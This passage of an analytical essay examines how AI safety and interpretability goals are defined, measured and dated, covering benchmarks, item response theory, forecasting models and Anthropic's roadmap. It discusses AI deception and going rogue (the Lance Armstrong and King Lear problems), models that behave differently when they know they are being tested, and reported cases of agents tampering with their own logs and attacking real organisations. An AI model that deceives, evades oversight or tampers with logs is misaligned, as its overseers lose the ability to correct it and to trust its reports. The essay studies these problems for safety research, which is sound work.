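None of the four meets all three standards. SAEs fail on reproducibility because the features they find depend on their training data. Lee and colleagues cite a feature for refusing requests that was found with chat-formatted text but did not carry over when the same model was given ordinary web text.

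The table is weaker evidence than it looks. It comes from a position paper that gives no rule for assigning the ratings, and five of the twelve are "maybe". It also leaves out newer methods such as natural language autoencoders, and it rates methods, whereas the question here is about the measures of them. Still, reproducibility is the standard that refinement depends on most, because researchers can't improve a measurement of something that changes each time they measure it.

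Lee and colleagues describe an ambiguity that better experiments could remove. Suppose a translation model learns from text in which every doctor is a man and every man is a doctor. A neuron that fires before the Spanish masculine "el" might respond to doctors or to men, and the training data can't show which. Researchers could find out by testing the neuron on a sentence about a female doctor or a man with another job. They wouldn't have to redefine anything, so ordinary refinement can resolve this ambiguity.

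They also describe a harder kind of ambiguity, in which several features influence the same behaviour and researchers have no principled way to decide which is the true mechanism. Bayat Makou and colleagues found a similar ambiguity in their interchangeable circuits. If every candidate passes every available test, researchers must say what would make one of them the true mechanism before another experiment can help.

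## Does the goal lack an operational definition, and does it need one?

Researchers can't say which mechanism is the true one until they agree on what an explanation of a model should achieve. Critics have complained for a decade that interpretability researchers have no such agreement, and alignment researchers have at least as many ideas of what would count as success.

### One word for several things

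Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, called the task of interpreting models underspecified. Researchers gave varied and sometimes conflicting reasons for wanting interpretable models, and many declared their own models interpretable without saying what they meant. Lipton distinguished transparency, which means that a person can follow how a model works, from post-hoc explanation, which is an account of the model's output produced afterwards. A model can have one without the other. A formula that adds up 10,000 weighted measurements is simple in form, but nobody could follow it, while an opaque network might come with a clear but false explanation. Lipton also questioned the common claim that linear models are interpretable and deep networks are not.

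Krishnan's *Against Interpretability* (2020) goes further. It argues that if "interpretable" has no precise meaning for an algorithm, the word does little to help solve the problems that made people ask for interpretability, and it is unclear whether there is an important "black box problem" at all. For example, someone who fears that a bank's model discriminates could compare its decisions on similar applicants without deciding whether the model is interpretable. The Google DeepMind team's later rule of judging tools by practical tasks similarly allows researchers to assess a tool without defining "interpretable". *Moving from mythos to diagnostics*, by Chen, Li and colleagues, describes the mismatch that such a rule is meant to prevent, in which researchers optimise for narrow technical objectives but describe the intended uses broadly and often vaguely.

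These critics were writing about machine learning in general, and mechanistic interpretability has a narrower aim. But in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) find a similar ambiguity in its central term, "feature." Researchers sometimes use the word for a part of the model, such as a neuron, and sometimes for a property of the input, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. If three neurons represent the bridge, the model has three features in the first sense and one in the second.

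Williams and colleagues also doubt that a network has one correct set of parts. Larger sparse autoencoders often split a feature into several finer ones, and researchers have no principled way to choose between the coarse and fine versions. That is a problem only if one of them must be right. Biologists study cells, organs and ecosystems without asking which level is the real one, and Williams and colleagues think the best way to divide a network likewise depends on whether someone wants to control its outputs, understand how it generalises or detect deception. On this view, the claim "we understand this model" is incomplete without a purpose. Researchers should name that purpose before seeing the results, though, because otherwise they can always name another if their method fails.

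### What would count as solving alignment?

Carlsmith, in *What is it to solve the alignment problem?* (2025), suspects that people often don't know what the alignment problem is. The essay offers a definition for superintelligent AI, meaning AI that is vastly better than any human expert at almost every cognitive task. Carlsmith says an AI has "gone rogue" if it seeks power, for instance by resisting shutdown or lying about its motives, when neither its user nor its designer intended this. Humanity loses control if rogue AIs become the dominant actors on the planet. To solve the problem, people have to meet four conditions:

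- Safety: they have avoided a loss of control.
- Benefits: some humans have access to the main benefits of superintelligence, such as cures for diseases, whether or not they use them.
- Creation: they have built superintelligent agents.
- Elicitation: they can safely get those agents to perform about as well as the agents could if they tried their best.

Carlsmith counts only a loss of control as failure. In his terms, people who never build such agents have avoided the problem, and people who build them and stay in control, but can safely use them only for a few tasks such as mathematics, have handled it.

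Carlsmith contrasts this definition with five other standards.

| Standard | What it requires | Why Carlsmith doesn't require it |
|---|---|---|
| Safety at all scales | People can safely go on to build the most powerful agents possible | Safe superintelligent AIs could help with that later |
| Fully competitive safety | People can do so while keeping up with even extremely reckless rivals | Safety need only be cheap enough for the competition that actually exists |
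| Permanent safety | Humanity never loses control | It attempts to control the future too tightly |
| Near-term safety | Humanity keeps control for roughly the first few decades | It depends on what people do with an aligned AI, as well as on aligning it |
| Complete alignment | AIs fully share the values people would endorse after ideal reflection | The main benefits probably don't depend on it |

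The same situation can meet one of these standards and fail the other. Suppose one company can safely use its superintelligent assistant, while a rogue system from a less careful company is about to take over. Carlsmith would say the first company has solved the alignment problem, but by the near-term standard nobody has. No measurement could settle this disagreement, because both sides already agree on the facts.

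The standards also require different metrics. Anyone aiming at complete alignment has to measure a model's values. Carlsmith's definition leaves the role of motives open, so an agent with quite different values could satisfy it if its circumstances kept it from going rogue. Researchers using that definition would measure how often agents go rogue and how much useful work people can get from them. For fully competitive safety, they would also have to measure the extra burden of being careful. A researcher who changes metrics may therefore be switching standards without noticing.

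Complete alignment may be hard even to state. Conitzer imagines ants that have aligned humans with whatever wishes ants can conceive of. The humans help with bridge building and defence but never get to do science, because the ants have no concept of it. Human concepts could likewise be too limited to give a superintelligence useful guidance. This is less of a problem for Carlsmith's definition, which mainly requires that AIs don't go rogue and can do useful work.

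Carlsmith's definition also has unclear edges. Suppose a company's written rules imply that its model should lie about its own safety properties when it thinks a terrorist is questioning it, but nobody who wrote the rules considered this case. It is hard to say whether the company intended the lie. Carlsmith replies that preventing flagrant cases is often enough. If the rules implied that the model should kill everyone, the writers would clearly not have intended that. This reply works well for catastrophes, but an ordinary audit includes many borderline cases, and its score depends on how the auditors classify them.

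### Clear goals that are hard to observe

In *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure*, Holden Karnofsky wishes AI safety research were more like car safety research. Engineers crash-test cars and get a good idea of what would happen on the road, and a mistake usually leads to a handful of accidents and a recall. He gives four reasons why AI is different.

The first is the Lance Armstrong problem. Armstrong won the Tour de France seven times and seemed unusually clean while many of his rivals were caught doping, but investigators later concluded that he had run a sophisticated doping programme. If a new training method reduces the number of deceptive incidents researchers notice, the model may have become more honest, or it may have become better at deceiving or at judging when it would get caught.

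The King Lear problem is that an AI may behave well as long as people can modify it or shut it down, and nobody can safely test what it would do if they lost that power. Lear's daughters flattered him until he gave them his kingdom, and then showed their contempt.

The lab mice problem is that researchers had to study systems too weak to show the behaviour that worried them. It has eased considerably since Karnofsky wrote. Claude Mythos 5 has attacked real organisations, and GPT-6 Astra's agents have tried to tamper with their own logs. The last reason, the first contact problem, remains. Methods that work on human-level AI might fail without warning on systems far more capable than any human.

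All four are problems of observation. Everyone knew what doping meant, but it was hard to catch Armstrong. One way to tell such a problem from a missing definition is to imagine an observer who knows everything a model has done and computed, and can rerun it in any situation. That observer could determine whether the model would seize power if it had the chance, so the question is clear even though people can't answer it. But the observer could not settle whether Gemini 2.5 Pro lied when it played a secret service agent, because the answer depends on how lying is defined.

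Loss of control has a fairly clear meaning, but no procedure would rule it out in advance, so the goal of avoiding it lacks an operational definition. If researchers keep replacing tests for a goal like this, they may be refining their measures of a real target.

### What safety benchmarks define

Yu and colleagues counted a benchmark as a safety benchmark if it served to prevent or mitigate harm from AI. They classified 210 by hand and treat the counts as indications of trends. Of these, 170 tested for known risks with fixed triggers, such as a set list of jailbreaks. Another 33 searched for new forms of known risks, five drew on known weaknesses of machine learning that safety tests usually neglect, and only two could reveal unforeseen dangers. Just 38% tied their definitions or proxies to an established framework, a regulation or a social standard. Thirty-six distinguished degrees of severity,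 14 of them on a principled basis.

Yu and colleagues conclude that the safety construct "remains under-specified" and that safety is not one thing. But benchmark designers in other areas often neglect definitions too. *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) cites a review of 445 language-model benchmarks, which found that more than half rested on a contested definition or none at all. The review also found that the designers of slightly less than half gave no evidence or argument that their benchmarks measured what they claimed. So a paper's lack of a definition is weak evidence that nobody could supply one.

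Yu and colleagues' own trial benchmark raises the harder question of whether safety is a property of a model or of its use. They tested how chatbots respond to American teenagers with mental-health problems. In scenarios involving a suicide attempt that caused injury, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 both fell below the standard for a good reply 12.5% of the time. Yet the estimated potential harm from GPT-5.6 Sol was about 14 times as great, because ChatGPT reaches far more teenagers, though this estimate is only illustrative. A parent choosing a chatbot would want the failure rate, while a regulator deciding which company to inspect first would want the total harm. Better data would make both figures more accurate, but people would still have to decide which one to call "safety".

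Refusing harmful requests should be easier to define. Stewart and colleagues chose it because companies deliberately train models to do it, so there could well be a single tendency behind the scores. They used a standard model from educational testing, in which the chance that an AI model passes an item is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the AI model's ability to refuse, b is the item's difficulty, and a is how sharply the item separates strong models from weak ones. When θ equals b, the model has a 50% chance of refusing. If refusal is a single tendency, one θ per model should be enough to predict that model's results on every item.

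It was not enough, and a version with three abilities did better. The abilities for direct requests and for requests set in a longer context were closely related, with a correlation of 0.785, but their correlations with the ability for copyrighted text were only 0.451 and 0.603. Stewart and colleagues suggest that a model's ability to reproduce a protected text depends mostly on whether it memorised the text in training, which has little to do with judging a request harmful. When they removed the copyright items, two abilities still predicted better than one, but the advantage fell from 0.064 to 0.015 on their measure of error. (The two comparisons used slightly different one-ability models.)

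In their second test, Stewart and colleagues compared 21 models from OpenAI with 11 from Anthropic. If one tendency explains the scores, two models with the same θ should be equally likely to pass any given item, whichever company built them. When they matched models on a single overall ability, 13 of the 398 items favoured one company's models. When they matched them separately on the three abilities, only one item did. A second statistical method found 17 such items with the single ability and two with the three abilities.

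Most of the apparent difference between the companies may therefore have come from adding unlike items together. Stewart and colleagues warn that accounting for the abilities separately could also have hidden real differences. The sample is small, many of the models are related, and two language models judged the replies, so another scoring method might give a different pattern.

Refusal is still meaningful, because people can usually agree whether a particular reply refuses a particular request. But researchers used one name for at least two abilities, which they can fix by reporting the abilities separately.

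### Bridgman against Cronbach and Meehl

Bridgman held that a concept was nothing more than the operations used to measure it. He accepted the odd consequence that length measured with a ruler and length measured with light are, strictly, two concepts. Scientists may use one name for both because the results agree where both methods work.

Under Bridgman's rule, "aligned according to an audit" and "aligned according to a refusal test" would be different concepts until someone showed that the two tests agreed. Each new metric would define its own concept, so no metric could mismeasure its target. Few safety researchers could accept this. If "clean" had meant only "passes the current drug tests", nobody could have said that the tests missed Armstrong's doping. Likewise, anyone who says that evaluation awareness spoils a score assumes that the model has some disposition beyond the score. The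 rule is still useful, since a company that followed it would have to say which test it means when it calls a model aligned.

The psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl took a different view in 1955. Psychologists wanted to measure traits, such as anxiety, that no single procedure could measure decisively. Branford and Kraft quote Cronbach and Meehl's principle that a test needs construct validation whenever it is supposed to measure something "not 'operationally defined'". For Cronbach and Meehl, a concept gets its meaning from a network of laws that connect it to other concepts and, at some points, to things people can observe. For instance, an anxiety test gains support if scores rise before an exam and are higher among people whom clinicians independently judge anxious.

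Alignment researchers who followed this approach would need a theory that makes predictions before they run the test. Suppose they want to measure a model's tendency to sabotage its users' work. They could predict that:

- models with a planted motive for sabotage will score higher than otherwise identical models
- the score will forecast sabotage in agents' ordinary work
- telling a model that it is in a test will not change the score
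- the score will not simply rise or fall with general capability.

Researchers have run similar checks on measures of other properties. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether their measure of unspoken suspicion fell when prompts became more realistic, and Ren and colleagues compared safety scores with capability. A sabotage metric that passed all four checks would deserve some trust even without an agreed definition of alignment.

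A failed prediction is harder to interpret, because the test, the theory or the experiment could be at fault. In the Sonnet 4.5 case, either a misleading test or the intervention could explain the result. If the theory is vague, researchers can always choose the explanation that suits them. Psychologists have had Cronbach and Meehl's method for 71 years and still disagree about what depression scales measure.

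Researchers can therefore begin without an operational definition, but they need predictions that could fail. Someone deciding whether to release a model also needs a procedure and a cutoff, both fixed before the results come in. That person doesn't have to claim that "aligned" means passing, and can choose a better procedure for the next model.

It is easier to agree on which results should count against a model. Nobody needed a definition of alignment to see that Mythos 5's attacks on real organisations were a failure. But a list of disqualifying results doesn't fully define alignment, because a model with a clean record may only be good at hiding its failures (the Lance Armstrong problem).

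### Four conditions and no pass mark

The most careful attempt to define the goal of interpretability comes from Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*. They give four conditions for a valid mechanistic explanation:

- It is model-level, meaning that it concerns the network itself and not the software around it.
- It is ontic, meaning that it refers to things that really exist in the network.
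- It is causal-mechanistic, meaning that it traces how the input leads to the output, step by step and without gaps.
- It is falsifiable, meaning that it makes predictions that could turn out wrong.

These conditions rule out many explanations, including those based only on correlations. But a valid explanation can still be false. For example, "GPT-2 writes 'Mary' because this component copies the name" is the right kind of claim even if an experiment refutes it.

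Ayonrinde and Jaburi therefore add a measure of faithfulness. An explanation is faithful to the extent that the activations it predicts at each layer of the network match the real ones. This is stricter than comparing outputs, because two programs can reach the same answer in different ways. Ayonrinde and Jaburi set no threshold for how close the match must be. They argue that the right precision depends on the user's purpose, since someone who wants a guarantee about a critical system needs a more exact explanation than someone who wants to steer or monitor a model. They say the way to measure precision also depends on the purpose.

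On this account, the DeepMind team's question of how low the error must be has no general answer. Even a perfect score would not be enough, because a complete list of a network's weights is sufficient to reproduce every activation, yet a human reader would understand almost nothing from it.

*Evaluating Explanations*, a companion paper by Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), starts from a case in which two teams explained how the same model did the same task, and their explanations both seemed valid but contradicted each other. Ayonrinde and Jaburi propose choosing between competing explanations by qualities such as accuracy, simplicity and success in predicting new data. These qualities can show that one explanation is better than another, but not that it is good enough. They also say that how to measure simplicity is still an open question.

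A method they favour, called compact proofs, comes closer to providing a pass mark. Researchers use an explanation of a model to prove that its accuracy is at least a certain figure. Better explanations give higher guarantees or shorter proofs. Suppose a small network picks the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. Running all 64⁴ inputs, about 16.8 million, gives its exact accuracy but requires no understanding of how it works. If an explanation lets someone prove an accuracy of at least 95% with a thousandth of the computation, that reduction is evidence of understanding. A user could set that guarantee and that limit on computation as the test an explanation must pass.

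Somebody still has to choose the 95% and the budget, and nobody yet knows how to get useful guarantees for much larger models. The proof is also about accuracy at a task, so to use it for safety, researchers would first have to describe safe behaviour precisely enough to score it.

A pass mark is easier to find where another profession already has one. Yu and colleagues took their standard for a good reply to a distressed teenager from an existing scale of therapeutic skills. Applying that standard still required judgement, and their automated grader agreed exactly with an expert on 77% of 30 sampled items.

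### From bug hunting to "aligned"

Some safety goals have an operational definition, and others hardly have an agreed meaning. The table lists them roughly from best defined to worst.

| Goal | Is the meaning clear? | Is there a procedure with a pass mark? |
|---|---|---|
| Match outside experts at finding ways round a model's safeguards | Yes, once someone specifies which dangers count | Yes, compare the two sets of results |
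| Refuse direct requests for dangerous help | Mostly, apart from borderline requests | Partly; testers choose the number of attempts and the acceptable failure rate |
| Behave the same in tests and in real use | Yes | Partly; researchers can estimate the gap, but their methods can disagree |
| Avoid losing control to rogue AI | Yes, in flagrant cases | No; nobody can safely stage the real opportunity |
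| Explain faithfully how a model does a task | Only for a stated purpose and precision | There are scores but no general threshold |
| Never deceive users | Disputed for role play and for models without settled beliefs | No; there is rarely independent ground truth |
| Be aligned, or be understood | No; several meanings compete | No |

The best-defined goals are also the narrowest. A company could meet the first two and still have a model that sabotages its users' work, so a pass mark alone is not a good reason to favour a goal.

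The goals lower down need different remedies. People could make "never deceive users" clearer by agreeing that role play doesn't count, although they would still need a way to find out what a model believes. Agreement would help much less with loss of control, because researchers lack a safe way to learn what a powerful system would do if it had a real chance to take over.

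## Can success be dated when the metric keeps changing?

The simplest way to date success is to pick a score, extend its trend and see when it reaches a chosen threshold. If the score is s today and rises by g a year, it will reach the threshold s* in

T = (s* − s) / g

years. Suppose an automated auditor finds a planted motive in 15% of its attempts this year and improves by 15 percentage points a year. It will reach 75% in (75 − 15) / 15 = 4 years.

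This forecast assumes that researchers will still use the same metric in four years and that 75% would count as success. Both assumptions can fail badly, as the neuron estimates show. The estimates of 1.7% in 2023 and about 90% in 2026 are not comparable, so a line through them is not a sound forecast, even though it reaches 100% in about four months. Readable neurons also would not prove that a model is safe.

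### How long does a metric last?

A small model, meant only as an illustration, shows how much churn matters to a forecast. If researchers replace metrics at a constant rate of h per year, the chance that a given metric survives for T years is

exp(−hT)

If h = 0.5, a metric lasts two years on average, and its chance of lasting four years is exp(−2), or about 14%. The auditor's trend would then most likely end before reaching 75%.

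The history of sparse autoencoders suggests that h = 0.5 is not absurd. In 2025, SAEBench replaced the leading metric of 2024, and in 2026, Chanin's audit discredited two of SAEBench's metrics. But these metrics are in the history because researchers replaced them, so they probably overstate the general rate. With h = 0.25, a metric has a 37% chance of surviving four years.

Assuming a constant rate is also too simple. Researchers tend to replace saturated tests, so a metric may be most likely to be dropped just before the forecast comes due. Other metrics, such as the Hamilton depression scale, become customary and last for decades even though no one has settled what they measure. Choosing metrics only for their durability would make the first assumption safer but might make the second less safe.

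### With links and without them

On the refinement reading, a forecast can outlive its metric, because researchers can convert old scores into new ones. Each conversion adds error. Suppose each link has a log error of 0.5, meaning that it typically makes the estimated waiting time too long or too short by a factor of e^0.5, or 1.65. At h = 0.5, a forecaster should expect about two replacements in four years. If their errors are independent, the total log error is

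√(0.5² + 0.5²) ≈ 0.71

and e^0.71 is about 2. So "four years" becomes "two to eight years", with about two chances in three of being right. The 95% range is roughly one to 16 years. If both links err in the same direction, perhaps because each new test is easier than it looks, the errors add up to 1.0 and the date is off by a factor of 2.7.

If the target is undefined, there is no link, because the old and new metrics need not have anything in common. The trend can still be used to forecast when an auditor will find 75% of the motives that researchers plant using today's methods. A forecaster can be right or wrong about that date, but it isn't the date on which alignment succeeds.

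A forecaster who is unsure between the readings can't average two dates, since one reading doesn't supply any. Probabilities can be averaged. Let p be the probability that the target is stable and the threshold is the right one, and F(t) the chance that the linked trend reaches the threshold within t years. Let q(t) be the chance that, if the target is undefined now, people both agree on a definition and meet it within t years. Then

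P(success within t years) = p · F(t) + (1 − p) · q(t)

The trend is evidence about F but not about q, so a cautious forecaster can report a range from q = 0 to q = 1. The table gives this range for p = 0.6 and the four-year forecast with two links.

| Years from now | Linked trend alone | Lowest combined chance | Highest combined chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16% | 10% | 50% |
| 4 | 50% | 30% | 70% |
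| 8 | 84% | 50% | 90% |
| 16 | 98% | 59% | 99% |

Someone who thinks quick agreement on definitions is unlikely should stay near the lowest figures. A 40% doubt about the target then moves their median date from four years away to eight. If p is 0.5 or less and q is close to zero, there is no median date, even if the trend is smooth.

Researchers can update p, the probability that the target is stable, by scoring the same systems with the old metric and the new one. Suppose they would find a workable link between the two sets of scores 80% of the time if the target is stable and 20% of the time if it isn't. By Bayes' rule, finding a link raises p from 0.6 to 0.86, and failing to find one lowers it to 0.27. One such comparison could change the forecast more than another year of scores on a single metric. On the mixed view, p also differs between targets and should be higher for "refuses direct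 requests for dangerous help" than for "is aligned".

### How capability researchers link benchmarks

People who forecast AI capabilities have the same trouble with replacement, since most of their benchmarks saturate within months or a few years. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 38 benchmarks on a single scale. They gave each model a capability C, and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α, and assumed that

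score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

Stewart and colleagues used the same curve for individual refusal items. Here it gives a model's average score on a whole benchmark. That score is 50% when C equals D.

The links come from models tested on more than one benchmark. Suppose an old model scores 50% on an easy benchmark and a new model scores 50% on a hard one, but neither was tested on the other's benchmark. A third model scored 88% on the easy benchmark and 12% on the hard one. With both slopes at 1, those scores put the third model 2 units above the easy benchmark and 2 units below the hard one, so the new model is 4 units above the old one.

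Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. They left out any model with scores on three or fewer benchmarks, because such a model would do little to link the benchmarks. The scale has no natural zero or unit, so they fixed the difficulty of one benchmark, WinoGrande, at 0 and its slope at 1, much as thermometer makers chose the freezing and boiling points of water.

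On this scale the best models had gained about 0.55 units a year (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67), roughly the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. Extending the line gives a score of about 4.4 in October 2028, up from GPT-5's 2.65. The team calls this forecast naive. When they tested the same method as of September 2024, just before reasoning models arrived, it slightly underestimated the next year's progress. The small miss is encouraging because the team chose that date as close to the worst case, but links between benchmarks can't show that progress is about to speed up.

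Linking also leaves open what a threshold means. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows quite what a capability score of 3 amounts to, so they related their scores to time horizons. A model's time horizon is how long a person would need for the tasks it can complete at a given success rate. The two measures agreed fairly well (R² = 0.85). The 2028 forecast then corresponds to tasks that take a person about 17 weeks (95% interval 2.6 to 30 weeks). The interval is wide, but an employer can picture 17 weeks of work and judge whether a model has done it.

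All this assumes that capability is one number, which the team admits is false. Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that uses images. Capability benchmarks agree with each other well enough for the simplification to work most of the time, but safety benchmarks don't.

### What would safety metrics need?

Data for linking safety benchmarks to one another now exist. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) tested 192 models on eight benchmarks with 5,255 items. Of these models, 169 had complete responses on all eight benchmarks, which is far more overlap than the capability researchers had.

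But a single safety score fitted the results poorly and explained only 47% of the variation in the models' abilities. Three abilities, which the team calls refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm, explained 77%. Some benchmarks reward opposite behaviour. Models that were good at refusing the harmful requests in HarmBench tended to do badly on OR-Bench-Hard, which rewards answering harmless requests that merely look harmful. The correlations of OR-Bench-Hard with HarmBench and with a similar refusal test, SORRY-Bench, were between −0.67 and −0.77. If a company trained its model to refuse more, the trend in its HarmBench scores would therefore point to an earlier date for success, and the trend in its OR-Bench-Hard scores to a later one.

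Researchers can still fit a single safety score. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) gives each model one "latent safety ability", but describes it as a summary of behaviour, not as correctness against a ground truth. Such a score may be good enough for ranking today's models efficiently, but it is not enough for forecasting, because a trend in the score could come from any mixture of abilities.

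Linking scores between benchmarks looks feasible when they measure the same ability. Scores on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench had a correlation of 0.89, so by the formula used earlier for depression scales, √(2 − 2r), a converted score would typically be off by 0.47 standard deviations. Refusal strictness and truthfulness had a correlation of 0.01, which gives an error of 1.41 standard deviations, worse than assigning every model the average score. A forecaster could continue a HarmBench refusal trend on SORRY-Bench, but not on TruthfulQA.

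Researchers who adopt a new benchmark could keep running the old one beside it at little extra cost. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues had a program choose each question based on the model's earlier answers, and about ten questions were enough to recover the full score on several benchmarks, at 1% to 3% of the usual cost. Researchers would have to run the two benchmarks together before the old one saturates, because no choice of questions can separate models that answer them all correctly.

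Models must also respond to the old and new tests in the same way. The team told models that they were being evaluated and should be as cautious as possible. When a model followed this instruction on only some of the HarmBench items, its answers formed a pattern that was improbable for a model of its general strictness. A statistical check for such patterns caught at least 80% of these cases, but also flagged 10% of ordinary models. A model that became cautious on every item looked like a stricter model, and could be detected only by comparison with an earlier measurement of the same model. A model that changed its behaviour without being told to might be harder to catch.

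Tests of agents are much further from being linked. To link the 2026 audits that used natural language autoencoders to earlier ones, someone would have to run the old auditor on the new audits and apply both scoring rules to the same reports. Safety researchers also lack a counterpart to the time horizon, though the number of serious violations per million agent runs in ordinary use is a plausible candidate. OpenAI's comparison of tests with real use is a step in that direction, although a count would miss undetected violations.

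### Interpretability by 2027

Several people and companies have attached dates to safety goals without such a scale. In his 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company aimed to ensure that "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. He also bet that interpretability would become an "MRI for AI" within five to ten years, meaning a check-up that would probably find a wide range of faults in even very advanced models, including tendencies to lie or seek power.

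Nobody could score the 2027 goal exactly. It doesn't specify how often a tool must succeed to be reliable, or whether the deadline falls at the start or the end of the year. "Most" is even harder to assess, because that would require counting all the model's problems, including those nobody has found.

A method ecologists use to count fish in a lake can roughly estimate the missing count. Suppose interpretability tools find 30 problems in a model, a separate team that studies only its behaviour finds 40, and 20 problems appear on both lists. The tools found half of the behavioural team's problems, so if the two searches are independent, they probably found about half of all the problems, and the total is about 60. The estimated share would be too high if some problems are hard for both searches to find, as a well-hidden motive might be. Even so, researchers could have checked whether they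 had met a goal of "at least half by this method".

The 2027 goal is vague, but it is unmet so far on any ordinary meaning of "reliably" and "most". The 2026 audits without access to training data had success rates of at most 15%, and Lindsey admits that the tools are not yet reliable enough to be a main defence. The wording will matter more if the tools improve enough for people to disagree about whether the goal has been met.

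The essay also shows how changing metrics can undermine a forecast. Amodei reported that Anthropic had found more than 30 million features in a medium-sized model, and guessed that even a small model might contain a billion concepts or more. Someone could have used those numbers to estimate that 3% of the concepts had been found, and then forecast when the figure would reach 100%. Within two years, Anthropic's team had moved its main effort away from the complete decomposition that this percentage would have tracked.

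Readers also disagreed about what Amodei's essay had claimed. *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI* began as a rebuttal of the view that only interpretability could reliably detect deception in advanced AI. Its author later added a note admitting that Amodei had not explicitly written anything that strong, but still doubted that interpretability would lead to highly reliable safeguards.

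### A company's dated goals

Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap, first published in February 2026, is a more useful test because it lists goals with dates and records what became of them. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company called the goals "ambitious but achievable" and accepted that missing them would "reflect poorly" on it. Anthropic's *Previous goals* gives the original wording of five goals that are no longer on the list.

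| Goal | Original date in 2026–27 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Beat outside participants at finding ways round safeguards | January 1, 2027 | Met on October 6, 2026 |
| Write a report on how long to keep customers' data | April 1, 2026 | Finished on March 29; Anthropic then set no further goal |
| Choose and begin ambitious security projects | April 1, 2026 | Two under way by April 2; the first phase of one later moved from May 15 to September 30 |
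| Publish policy proposals | July 1, 2026 | Declared complete by July 8 |
| Uphold the document that describes how Claude should behave | October 1, 2026 | Reworded in July, retired on October 19 |

The test for the goal of beating outside participants was whether Anthropic's own findings were "more substantial in aggregate". The automated system won 23 of its 24 comparisons with the best human submission and tied the other. It took one or two days, while the human contests had taken weeks or months. Applying the test still required some judgement, because beating the best single entry each time is not quite the same as matching everything that hundreds of people found together. But an outsider with access to the submissions could repeat the comparison and dispute the result.

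Reports, proposals and prototypes are easy to date for a different reason: people can check that they exist. Meeting such a deadline shows that a company carries out its plans, but it is weak evidence that the models are safer. When Anthropic moved the security project's deadline by four and a half months, it said it had put the staff on work with a larger safety benefit. It then met the revised goal on time, although it had done little on the physical security controls in the original plan.

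The alignment goal also consisted mainly of activities. Anthropic would keep its public document up to date, check a sample of training data against it, and assess the models' behaviour. It could have done all of this and still had a misaligned model. Anthropic stopped running the training data check routinely because it found nothing that existing reviews had missed. That result did not show whether the data were sound or the check was too weak to detect problems.

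The archived text comes closer to defining success, though it gives no date. In the long term, Anthropic wanted flagrant violations of the document that Claude itself could detect to be rare in real use or to require a jailbreak. A forecaster could put a date on that goal if a number replaced "rare" and an independent group counted the violations. Meeting it would be a milestone but not the whole of alignment, because it leaves out violations that Claude can't recognise.

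Anthropic promised to try not to weaken goals merely because it couldn't meet them. Outsiders can't yet tell whether a harder goal will follow the one it retired. Anthropic still expects to be carrying out systematic alignment audits consistently by the time AI could automate the work of large research teams, which it thinks might be as soon as early 2027. The alignment section of the October roadmap has no dated goal for doing these audits consistently. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a critic's post about the policy behind the roadmap, describes the roadmap as mostly very high level, with some good details.

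The roadmap also gives confidence levels in words rather than numbers. Anthropic had "moderate confidence" both in the goal it met almost three months early and in parts of the one it retired. If it had written 60% or 80%, readers could eventually have checked whether it meets its goals about as often as it expects.

### Fifteen experts and a cutoff

*Safety timelines*, a 2022 post from the group Apart Research, proposed a direct way to score the largest goal, solving alignment. Fifteen recognised experts would each estimate the probability that transformative AI built with a proposed solution would increase human flourishing in the five years after its release, assuming nobody used the AI maliciously. The proposal would count as a solution if the average estimate exceeded a cutoff, for which the post suggested 75%, 85% or 95%.

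This is an operational definition, with a procedure and a pass mark, so a forecaster could put a date on the panel's approval. But the panel measures expert opinion. If 12 members say 95% and three say 10%, the average is 78%, which passes at the lowest cutoff even though a fifth of the panel expects a disaster or something near it. Whoever chooses the panel could often determine the result, because expert opinion varies so widely. The estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe collected in the post run from a tiny fraction of 1% to 90%.

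Small changes in the question can also change the estimate. One researcher complained in the comments that the post had presented a 30% estimate for a very specific scenario as if it applied to a whole approach to alignment. The researcher now put that scenario nearer 50% and the broader question at something like 10%. A panel would have to fix the wording of its question as carefully as its cutoff.

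The post also included an illustrative estimate of when alignment would be solved. At a meeting of 14 people in London, the few who had estimated a date gave none later than 2037. The post treated the date as a normal distribution centred on 2037 with a standard deviation of 10 years. Comparing this with a public forecast for the arrival of a weak form of artificial general intelligence (AGI) gave a 58.73% chance that the solution would come first, though the two decimal places are not meaningful. The same distribution gives about a 7% chance that alignment had been solved before 2022, when the post appeared. The calculation also treats the two dates as independent, although faster AI progress could speed up safety research or leave less time for it.

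A commenter suggested looking instead at comparable past research programmes, such as those funded by old government grants, and recording how long each took. This method doesn't extrapolate any safety metric, so a change of metric can't break the trend. Someone would have to judge which programmes resemble alignment and when each succeeded, and programmes with clear endings would be easier to find in the records than those that faded away.

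### Ten or twenty per cent done

In 2026 Roger Dearnaley, who has followed alignment since 2009, guessed that the work was about 10% done, or perhaps 20% leaving aside the laborious detail. The guess was based partly on effort. Dearnaley estimated that AI safety had taken 3,600 to 27,000 person-years so far, compared with 15,000 to 30,000 for making steam engines safe and more than three million for the rocketry that led to the Moon landings, and thought alignment would probably take an amount between those two.

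These figures imply a wide range for the total work required. If 3,600 person-years is 20% of the work, the whole job takes 18,000. If 27,000 is 10%, it takes 270,000, or 15 times as much. Dearnaley also assumed that the field grows by about 20% a year, so cumulative work multiplies by two and a half in five years. At that rate, getting from 20% to 100% would take about nine years, and getting there from 10% would take nearly 13.

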